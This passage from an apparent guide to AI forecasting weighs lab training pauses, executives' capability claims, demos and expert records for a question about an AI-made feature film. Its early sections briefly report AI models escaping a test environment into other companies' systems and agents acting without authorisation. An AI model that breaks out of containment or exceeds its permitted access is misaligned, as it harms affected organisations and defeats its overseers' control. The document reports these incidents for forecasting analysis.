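OpenAI's August pause followed an incident in which its models got out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that the Astra model "may" reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by receiving scores for its attempts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations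 continued, so a forecaster who took "pause" to mean a complete stop would have overestimated the interruption.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An outsider who assumed the pause lasted until the announcement would have counted 33 days instead of 11.

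When OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, the capability clearly existed but wasn't ready for the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. By early December a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index. A forecasting question about the release of GPT-6.1 might therefore never resolve Yes, while one about public access to that level of ability would have resolved at most about ten weeks later than without the delay.

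Anthropic's pretraining delay came at a much earlier stage, so it is not evidence of whether the next model will be good. Dario Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, in an essay passage quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In the essay's notes, he says that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some but not all of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If they made up a third of it, a six-week pause would delay the next model by four weeks.

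Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic must be "satisfied" with its progress to start in January. Only Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory, so its readiness is a poor basis for forecasting a precise date.

Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company limited its own use of one model while testing continued. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model to help develop more capable ones. Each wait would slightly delay the next generation, and the delays would add up if AI came to do most of the research. With three generations a year, they would total at most six weeks, and less if the company could do other work in the meantime.

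### Are safety reasons publicity or cover?

Critics have accused AI companies of exaggerating danger since 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, over possible misuse. It released the model nine months later and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Several of the people involved later founded Anthropic. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), the blogger Manton Reece says GPT-2 now seems quaint. He adds that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company that would keep earning revenue during it.

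The GPT-2 case gives little reason to doubt a company's claim that a capability exists. OpenAI may have been wrong about the danger, but the model could write the text that the company said it could. A forecaster who wants to know when a system will exist can therefore believe the claim about ability and remain sceptical about the claim of danger.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a stronger objection, that outsiders can't check Anthropic's dates. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, which would make the gap part of its normal cycle. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is possible, but an employee may find it hard to prove that a company would have started a training run in November if it hadn't planned the pause.

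The main reply to the critics is that the delays take staff and computing away from other work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had temporarily moved 25% of its product engineers from development to security, according to a Bulgarian report, Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола*. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors. It would be strange for the companies to do all this only for publicity.

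Yet nearly all of these figures come from the companies. OpenAI wrote in November that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026), but the pause lasted only 11 days. Amodei has said that keeping Anthropic's Mythos model back from February to June probably used up much of a lead of several months, which would be a far larger sacrifice. Tech Trenches points out that he did not disclose this until October, in a defensive post. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

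Outside evidence is strongest for OpenAI's security problems. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The evaluators had not verified the repairs, but they had no obvious reason to help OpenAI invent the faults. Anthropic's delay has less outside support, since the best evidence for it is the admission in the company's own prospectus.

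When a company blames safety for a delay, its later releases can help show whether it was hiding a weak model. If the product disappoints or never appears, that suspicion becomes more plausible. OpenAI's quick move from GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2 counts against the suspicion in its case. The evidence on Sora is mixed, because the safety concerns were serious enough to lead to months of testing, but Bloomberg had also seen faults that OpenAI had good reason to play down.

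Forecasters can account for a company's delay without settling its motives. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that Anthropic's pause was only a normal gap in its schedule, and expect a real pause to set the next model back by four weeks. The expected delay is then 0.8 × 4, or a little over three weeks. The possibility of an extension in January would raise that figure. For a deadline in late 2028, siding with Anthropic's critics or its defenders changes the expected delay by a few weeks.

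### One firm's delay and the field's date

Most questions about a capability threshold are about whether any company will reach it, so one company's delay matters less to the forecast than to that company's customers. Suppose three firms each have an independent 40% chance of reaching a threshold by the deadline. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If one firm gives up, the chance that at least one of the other two succeeds is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Losing a firm with a 40% chance therefore lowers the overall chance by only 14 percentage points.

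A delay is usually less drastic than giving up. If it lowers one firm's chance of reaching the threshold from 40% to 30%, the chance that at least one firm reaches it drops only from 78% to 75%.

Firms' chances of success are linked because they buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so a problem that stops one may stop the others. For example, three firms might each have a 70% chance of success if the threshold is easy to reach and a 10% chance if it is hard. If the two cases are equally likely, each firm has a 40% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 62%, compared with 78% if their outcomes were independent, because their failures tend to happen together.

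| How the firms' chances are related | At least one of three succeeds | One firm quits for reasons of its own | One firm fails, and the cause may affect all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78% | 64% | 64% |
| Easy world or hard world | 62% | 55% | 37% |
| All succeed or all fail | 40% | 40% | 0% |

When a firm quits for reasons of its own, such as a change of strategy, correlation makes the loss smaller. In the middle row, the field's chance drops only seven points because the firms partly duplicate one another. When a firm tries and fails, correlation makes the loss larger because the failure is evidence that the world is hard. The probability of the hard world rises from 50% to 75%, each remaining firm's chance drops from 40% to 25%, and the field's chance drops to 37%. A delay should therefore move the forecast by seven points or by 25, depending on the reason for it.

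Sora's closure had both company-specific and industry-wide elements. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products, while The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* notes that xAI and Google carried on with video. But Axios reports that all the leading AI companies were short of computing power. The day after the closure, ByteDance's video service Jimeng raised the price of a 15-second clip from 45 credits to 120, according to DoNews. The timing could be a coincidence, or ByteDance may have seen a chance to charge more with a rival gone. If expensive computing caused both decisions, a forecaster should slightly lower their estimate of every video developer's chances.

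A firm's exit can also help its rivals, which may gain its customers and staff, as happened when Peebles left OpenAI. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reports that his new company planned to train its own video models for film-makers, a group more relevant to the film question than the users of Sora's social app. Kling, the video business of China's Kuaishou, has raised almost $3 billion. DoNews reports that Kling's managers don't expect a profitable quarter until the end of 2028, so it will still depend on investors' patience when the film question closes.

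At present, companies mostly decide on safety pauses separately. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), companies might all prefer a joint slowdown, but any one that slows alone loses ground to the rest. That would explain why pauses by single firms have been short. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. A binding agreement, such as one that used capability thresholds to slow development, would delay all the firms together, so the disadvantage of slowing alone would no longer apply.

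For the film, suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 gave the field a 22% chance and thought OpenAI and three other developers were equally likely to succeed. If their chances were independent, each would have about a 6% chance, and losing OpenAI would lower the total to 17%. That probably overstates the loss, since rivals could take over some of OpenAI's customers and researchers, and OpenAI may license the model. Subtracting the five points from a forecast made in December would also be a mistake if that forecast already accounted for which companies were still making video models.

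Pauses of text models matter less, but they still matter because general models increasingly plan and assemble videos as well as write about them. DoNews describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra received one open-ended instruction and then researched, scripted, narrated and edited a video about its own release. If every such model slipped by six weeks, the film would lose about that much of the 25 months that remain, which at a steady rate would lower a 22% forecast by about one point.

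## Weighing claims that a jump in capability is near

Companies usually explain delays to systems they have already built or started to build, but their leaders also make claims about abilities that no system has yet. A believable claim of this kind should change a forecast more than any release date. In a June 2026 post on X, Elon Musk promised "Full movies by the end of this year". A forecaster who believed him would have raised the film question's probability from about 20% to well over half.

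### Five tests

A forecaster can ask five questions about a claim that a jump in capability is near, in this order. Is it specific enough to be proven wrong? Does the speaker know something outsiders don't? What would the speaker lose if it were wrong? How have the speaker's earlier predictions turned out? Has anyone independent checked it?

Specificity is the first thing to check, because nobody can compile a track record from claims that cannot turn out false. A vague claim also gives the speaker several chances to be right. If it has four possible readings, each with an independent 30% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and the speaker can point to that one afterwards. Readings of the same sentence usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 30%.

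Private knowledge helps most with claims about the next few months. OpenAI finished GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so an employee who said in late 2022 that AI would soon do well on exams could have been describing something they had seen. An insider's advantage shrinks as the predicted date gets further away, because nobody has seen a model from three years ahead.

The consequences of a wrong claim depend on where the speaker makes it. Anthropic risked lawsuits over the wording of its prospectus, whereas someone who posts a wrong prediction on X risks very little. A speaker's track record is useful only if it includes all their dated predictions, because people remember the most embarrassing misses and the most impressive hits.

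An independent check can outweigh everything else. If an outside tester has measured the ability, the speaker's motives hardly matter.

When someone always says "soon", the claim is weak evidence. Suppose a speaker would say that AI films are a year away with probability 0.98 if that were true and 0.95 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, which moves a 22% forecast to 22.5%. Repeating the claim every month adds nothing. If the same speaker unexpectedly said that films were further off, the ratio would be 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the forecast would drop to 10%. Only the rare pessimistic remark carries much information. If the event ever happens, the speaker will eventually be right, but the repeated claims won't have helped anyone predict when.

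Three recent claims show how the tests work in practice.

| Test | Musk: a full-length AI *Odyssey* by the end of 2026 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to fail? | Title and date, no length | Date, but not whose code | Date, and later a definition |
| Private knowledge? | Unreleased video models | Anthropic's own code records | Unreleased models and internal tests |
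| Cost of being wrong | Very low | Low | Low |
| Record | Poor on dates | Too early, right direction | Five of seven product dates kept |
| Independent check? | Anyone can watch the result | Partial | OpenAI took the measurements |

### Musk's AI films

In his June post, Musk was responding to a trailer for an ancient epic, which a creator called Heavy Pulp had made with a new version of Grok Imagine, xAI's video tool. Tomorrow's World Today (2026) reports that the characters' faces stayed the same from shot to shot and that the tool generated dialogue and sound effects along with the pictures. Both were advances, but Musk didn't specify who would make the films, how long they would be or how much of the work people would do. On the loosest reading, his prediction had already come true, because the 95-minute *Hell Grind* premiered in May.

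On 22 July Musk made a much more specific promise, that Grok Imagine would make "a full-length movie of The Odyssey" before the end of the year, and that it would be historically accurate and true to Homer. As Mullick (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Grok will make a full-length ‘Odyssey’ film*, he gave no running time and did not explain how the tool would keep a whole feature consistent. It is unclear what historical accuracy means for a poem full of gods and monsters. Musk had spent months attacking Christopher Nolan's new film of the same poem, mainly over its casting, so he had a reason to announce a rival film whether or not xAI could make one. This pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

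In late October Grok Imagine's account posted a seven-minute "Episode 1". xAI had worked with Wonder Studios, which specialises in AI films, and the director Dev Walker, according to *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The announcement did not give the number of episodes to come. The stated aim had also changed. *Grok Imagine’s AI-generated Odyssey has arrived. Be afraid. Be very afraid* (Clarke, 2026) quotes a post describing "a series of short episodes" intended to get criticism from film-makers and improve the company's models.

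An 80-minute film would need 12 episodes of that length, and the first took about 14 weeks from Musk's promise. Aktuálně.cz's *Vzpoura průměrnosti. Elon Musk „natočil“ vlastní Odysseu. Jde o zcela zbytečný odpad*, a review from about mid-November, still describes only the first episode. The deadline is a few weeks away, so the chance of meeting it is probably a few percent at most. Even a finished series would be weak evidence on the film question, because a human director and a studio took part.

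Viewers ridiculed the episode for its plastic-looking characters, abrupt cuts and modern English dialogue. This is weaker evidence of its quality than it seems, because they knew who had made it and many had taken sides in the argument about Nolan's film. A blind test with matched films would separate their reactions to the episode itself from their reactions to its maker and the argument. Clarke, who disliked the episode, wrote that a few years earlier such images would have required a team of dozens working for many months.

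Musk's earlier deadlines are a better guide than the reviews. In 2011 his company SpaceX planned to launch its Falcon Heavy rocket for the first time in 2013, but it first flew in 2018. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. In 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in June 2025 in part of Austin, with an employee in each car. xAI also missed its dates for Grok 3 and Grok 5.

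Musk missed all five deadlines, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 7 chance, or 14%, that he would meet the next one. This is probably too low for his promises in general, because these cases are famous and people remember failures. Dismissing the substance of what he says could also be a mistake, since SpaceX did build the Falcon Heavy, about five years late. A forecaster can reasonably ignore Musk's dates and still take his choice of project as a sign of where his companies will spend money.

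### What a demonstration leaves out

Claims that a jump is near often come from an impressive clip, like the trailer behind Musk's June post. People who assume from such a clip that the system can produce more like it on request can be very wrong, as the 2024 short film *Air Head* shows. The film, about a man with a yellow balloon for a head, was one of the first that outside artists made with OpenAI's Sora. The German broadcaster DW described it as indistinguishable at first glance from a live-action movie.

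All the footage did come from Sora. But three people worked on the film for one and a half to two weeks, according to fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), an interview with Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production. Sora could not keep the balloon the same from one shot to the next. Sometimes it wasn't yellow, and sometimes it had a face on it, so the team recoloured it and removed the faces by hand. Many clips came out in slow motion for no clear reason, and the team had to speed them up.

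One shot was meant to rise from the character's jeans to his balloon head, but Sora kept including the head in the frame, so the team generated a tall picture and cropped it to imitate the camera movement. They also corrected the colours, added film grain, increased the resolution with separate software and used their own music. Cederberg recorded the character's voice himself. TechRadar's *Turns out the viral 'Air Head' Sora video wasn't purely the work* concluded that AI had played a smaller part than people had been led to believe.

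Cederberg guessed that the team generated about 300 times as much footage as it used, but he admitted that his maths was bad, and the figure doesn't fit his other estimate of "hundreds" of clips. For a 90-second film, a ratio of 300 to 1 means seven and a half hours of footage, or 1,350 to 2,700 clips of 10 to 20 seconds. If the team made 600 clips averaging 15 seconds, the ratio would be 100 to 1. The hobbyist who used language models to make a feature in 2026 generated about eight times as much footage as ended up in the film. The two may have had very different standards, but if even part of the drop in the ratio reflects better models, it is more useful evidence of progress than either film.

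Short demonstrations also hide faults that matter in a long film. Suppose each shot has a 99% chance of being free of visible errors. A trailer with 20 shots will have no visible errors 82% of the time, even if nobody selects the best takes. An 80-minute film made of five-second shots has 960 of them, so it will contain about ten bad shots on average, and its chance of having none is less than 1 in 10,000. Released films contain mistakes too, so the film question doesn't require perfection, but a trailer is too short to show whether a system would make ten errors in a feature or a hundred.

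A forecaster should therefore find out how many attempts a demonstration took, who chose among them, what people changed afterwards and whether an outsider can repeat it with a new prompt. If the company won't answer, the demonstration shows only that a good result is possible with an unknown amount of help.

### Amodei and 90% of code

Dario Amodei made his best-known short-term prediction on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. Amodei said only that the second outcome might happen, so that prediction could hardly turn out false, though many reports treated it as a firm forecast. The first prediction could turn out false, but only once someone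 had decided whose code to count and what counts as code.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, tried to settle the matter about seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It relied on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. "Merged" code is code that programmers have added to a shared project.

| Whose code, and which code? | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Did the prediction come true? |
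|---|---|---|
| All professional software | Lower than at Anthropic | No |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Possibly |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Yes |

Amodei used the ambiguity to defend his prediction. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood was more troubled by his reluctance to admit the error than by the error itself, and advised readers not to rely on his offhand statistics.

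Others judged the prediction differently. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the speech by a blogger who had expected to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile".

Later figures from Anthropic also disagree. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads its programming tool Claude Code, claimed that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). In June Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude's share of merged code in May was more than 80%. Both figures could be true if Cherny counted differently, but a company whose share was close to 100% would probably not publish "more than 80%". This fits Redwood's advice to trust a precise figure in an official document over a remark on social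 media.

If AI's share of merged code was still below 90% in May 2026, Amodei's prediction was at least eight months late. By then, 14 months had passed since he made it, more than three times the four and a half months at the middle of his range. But Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. A sceptic who dismissed the prediction as hype and expected AI to write a tenth of the company's code by mid-2026 would have been much further off than Amodei.

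Amodei later told Patel that AI had improved about as fast as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That is a good record for a ten-year forecast, but an error of one year is at least twice the whole period covered by his prediction about code. His forecasts of the direction of progress therefore deserve more weight than his dates. In January 2026 he made another short-term forecast, that AI might be doing most of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. It will also be hard to judge, because nobody has defined "most" of the work.

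A prediction can also come true without the jump in capability it seems to imply. Redwood guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader replied that at a company with strict standards for merged code, anything less than a fourfold gain would be surprising. Measuring the share of code written by AI would not settle that disagreement.

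### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might "totally fail". On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company had reached the first goal on time, by its own measurements.

OpenAI defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. This definition is more specific than anything in Musk's or Amodei's predictions. But Altman's original post gave no task length, and a definition cannot restrict a company much if the company only settles the details when it announces success.

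The evidence is also open to dispute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Those tasks took about one working day, and the definition requires several. OpenAI can reply that human interns need help too, and that "under human direction" allows for it. Whether OpenAI reached the goal therefore depends on how much help is allowed, which the definition doesn't specify.

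An independent test from July had less favourable results, though it used a harder task. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. This finding and OpenAI's can both be right, because OpenAI claimed only that its system could do well-defined tasks, whereas open-ended research requires judgement about what to try next.

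Suppose a forecaster gave OpenAI a 50% chance of actually reaching its goal on time. If the company succeeded, it would almost certainly announce success, with probability 0.95. If it narrowly missed, it might still announce success by finding a definition that fitted, with probability 0.5. An announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which raises the forecast to 66%. The same announcement from an outside evaluator with access to the same tasks and records would deserve a much higher ratio, because the evaluator would have no target to meet.

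### When outsiders expect too little

Despite these three cases, cutting every bold claim by a fixed amount can fail badly, as FrontierMath shows. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

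The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, describes a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, after the institute dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would equal about 9% on the sound problems. OpenAI's past access to many FrontierMath problems is a better reason for caution, although Astra also leads on mathematics in Epoch AI's wider index.

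If someone had claimed in July 2025 that AI would solve nearly all of these problems within 14 months, two rules of thumb for discounting bold claims would have given badly wrong forecasts. Halving the claimed gain would have led to an expected score of about 51%, and doubling the time would have put near-complete success in November 2027.

Applying the five tests would have worked better for this claim than a flat discount. The claim named a score and a date, and an outside institute was ready to measure the result. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score on the easier FrontierMath problems had already risen from about 2% to 25.2%, by OpenAI's own measurement. This evidence would not have justified near-certainty, but it would have justified much more confidence than Musk's *Odyssey* claim did, which had no comparable measurements behind it.

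A score near zero also makes a benchmark look further out of reach than it is. On the logit scale, the rise from 5% to 97.6% covers 6.6 units. If the models had gained at a constant rate on that scale, they would have taken less than six months to go from 20% to 80%. Someone who tested them before that stretch and again soon after it would have seen them go from almost no ability to near-mastery.

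Expert panels have made the same mistake on programming. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

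One commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added only two to the total. The small set also makes the score imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 58%. The improvement was smaller than the headline suggests, but it still far exceeded the median expert's expectation.

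A likely reason for the sudden gains in mathematics and programming is that a computer can check many of the answers, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the correct ones. No program can reliably judge whether an 80-minute film is any good, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that video will improve in the same way. But parts of the task, such as keeping a face the same, are easier to check automatically and could improve quickly.

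### Do insiders predict better than outsiders?

A mistake in the most often cited study of AI predictions makes expertise look worthless. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used their colleagues' database of 257 predictions made from the 1950s onwards. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges.

The two researchers first tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. The data didn't support it. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death. A second theory, that people always predict AI is about 20 years away, fit the data better. Of 62 predictions by supposed experts, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of 33 by supposed non-experts. Fifteen older predictions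 that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* later found that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person arrived at their prediction. One entry in that column, "expert authority", covered both experts relying on intuition and non-experts citing experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding that experts were no different from non-experts was an error, but RAND's review of AGI forecasting still repeats it.

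Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's actual field:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". They may have known more, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to work on it. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that this self-selection moves the median forecast about two decades earlier. It also guessed that forecasts people volunteer, rather than give in a survey, are skewed up to another decade earlier because short timelines get more attention. These estimates are for forecasts of distant human-level AI and shouldn't be applied to short-range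 claims, such as one about next year's video model.

The same selection probably operates inside companies today. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the most advanced AI companies do, but industry professionals' forecasts don't differ systematically from those of computer scientists, economists or policy specialists. The leaders therefore seem to be more optimistic than the industry as a whole. It will take years to learn whose forecasts were more accurate.

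AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has argued that technical expertise is not a strong reason to trust insiders more, since universities have just as much of it. jsr6720's *AI Hype machine*, a personal web page, quotes their example of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. When OpenAI needed money, he had reason to promote the idea that larger models would keep improving. After he started a smaller company with much less capital, he began to talk about the limits of that approach. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but each position suited his interests at the time.

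Universities can match a company's expertise but not its access to unreleased models and internal tests. That access helps the company assess results that already exist and predict what methods it has already tried will produce, as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's error rate showed.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress from known methods, money and work, from "insight", which requires a new idea. People predict grind fairly well, although usually not on their own projects, and predict insight badly. A forecaster can trust a prediction based on grind only if the speaker has shown that no new idea is needed. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also found that models did better than expert judgement and that experts were generally overconfident.

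For the film, generating more footage and using software to reject the bad takes is grind, and an insider who had measured how quickly the rejection rate was falling could make a useful forecast from it. Keeping a performance and a plot convincing for 80 minutes may need an insight. If a developer published its rejection rates for scenes of one, five and ten minutes, and outsiders could reproduce them, that would justify a likelihood ratio of perhaps 3, raising a 22% forecast to 46%. Another promise of full films by the end of the year should not change the forecast.

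## Combining the evidence, revising and keeping score

A forecaster who has worked through the film question has several probabilities for the same event and needs to combine them into one. There are two ways to average them, which sometimes give very different answers.

### Averaging the odds

Suppose an optimistic forecaster starts from 30%, about what Laplace's rule gave, puts the chance at 50% after looking at the trends, and finds a crowd forecast of 40%. The plain average is 40%. The other method turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root:

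(0.43 × 1 × 0.67)^(1/3) = 0.66

Odds of 0.66 to 1 equal a probability of 40%, so the two methods agree here. Statisticians call the second result the geometric mean of the odds. In the table below, one input changes at a time.

| Starting probability | Trends | Crowd | Geometric mean of odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 35% | 37% |
| 30% | 22% | 40% | 30% | 31% |
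| 30% | 50% | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| 1% | 50% | 40% | 16% | 30% |

The methods differ noticeably only in the last row, where the film's starting probability is 1%, the figure that the record of open mathematical conjectures implied. On the odds scale, 1% is much further from 50% than 20% is, so it lowers the result sharply.

The geometric mean of the odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether forecasts are averaged before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two forecasters say 10% and 50%, and news arrives with a likelihood ratio of 3. Updating each forecast gives 25% and 75%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 50%. Averaging first gives 25%, which also updates to 50%. With plain averages of the probabilities, updating first gives 50% and averaging first gives 56%.

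If a forecaster thinks that exactly one of several models is right, and that each is equally likely to be right, the laws of probability require a plain average. The earlier calculation combined the four rules for a starting probability this way. The geometric mean suits forecasts that each draw on somewhat different evidence, as a trend and a crowd do, but one reckless forecast can dominate it. Adding a fourth forecast of 0.1% to the optimist's three inputs would cut the result from 40% to 12%, so a forecaster should ask for the reasons behind any figure that close to zero.

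### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging works badly when two inputs overlap. The forecaster reached 22% by slightly adjusting the 20% starting probability to reflect the trends. Averaging the two figures would count the starting probability twice, so the forecaster should keep only the 22%.

Market prices cause the same problem, though less visibly, because they already reflect news that traders have seen. Manifold's main film market stood at 38% in May 2025 and 26% on 18 April 2026. In between, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and comments on Manifold show that traders sold because of it. One account, apparently an AI agent's, called the closure a major negative signal, estimated the chance at 12% to 15% and bet on No. A forecaster who started from the April price and applied a likelihood ratio of 0.75 for the closure would get 21%, but would have counted the closure twice.

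Comparing dates helps to avoid this. The price of Alexander's market had risen to 32% by 10 June, the latest value available. That price probably reflects *Hell Grind*, which premiered at Cannes in May, but it can't reflect Musk's July promise of an AI *Odyssey* or the episode xAI released in October.

A recent date doesn't always mean new information, however. The 138-minute AI film *Raphael* was due in South Korean cinemas on 25 November, but it had opened a festival in Busan in 2025 and appeared at the Cannes film market in May, according to The Korea Times' *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen* (2026). Traders could have known about it by June.

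### A final number for the film

The June price needs converting because Alexander's market has a deadline of early 2028, not the end of 2028. That deadline was about 19 months away in June, so a 32% chance is roughly 2% a month. At the same rate, the chance for the 25 months from early December to the end of 2028 is 40%, which is the optimist's crowd figure.

However, Alexander's market accepts private systems and doesn't require a blind test. If there is an 80% chance that a capable system would be open to the public in time, and an 80% chance that somebody would then test it with 400 viewers, the 40% falls to 26%. This calculation ignores two smaller differences, which may or may not cancel out. The film question requires lower quality than that of a big-budget studio film, but it counts only the first film the system returns.

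The forecast for the film is 24%, the geometric mean of the 22% from trends and the 26% from the crowd. It is well below the optimist's 40%, mainly because the optimist thinks the trends justify 50%, which no long series of video measurements supports.

Some forecasters would give a lower probability. FutureSearch (2026) considered a question much like Alexander's and called success "highly improbable", without giving a number. It cited the short clips and the human labour behind *Hell Grind*, as well as film-makers' preference for tools they can direct.

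If "highly improbable" means 8% by January 2028, the same conversion gives 7% for the film question, and including that figure would lower the average to 16%. But the trend figure is only 22% partly because of the short clips and the human labour, so giving FutureSearch a full third of the weight would count them twice.

Other crowd forecasts about AI films don't belong in the average. In October 2025 Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) showed a median of June 2029 for such a film topping a popular streaming service. A straight line between the quartiles gives about a 45% chance by the end of 2028. That event requires popularity, which the film question doesn't, and may allow any amount of human direction, so it might include a film like *Raphael*, which took 14 months of editing to keep its characters consistent.

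### One number or a range

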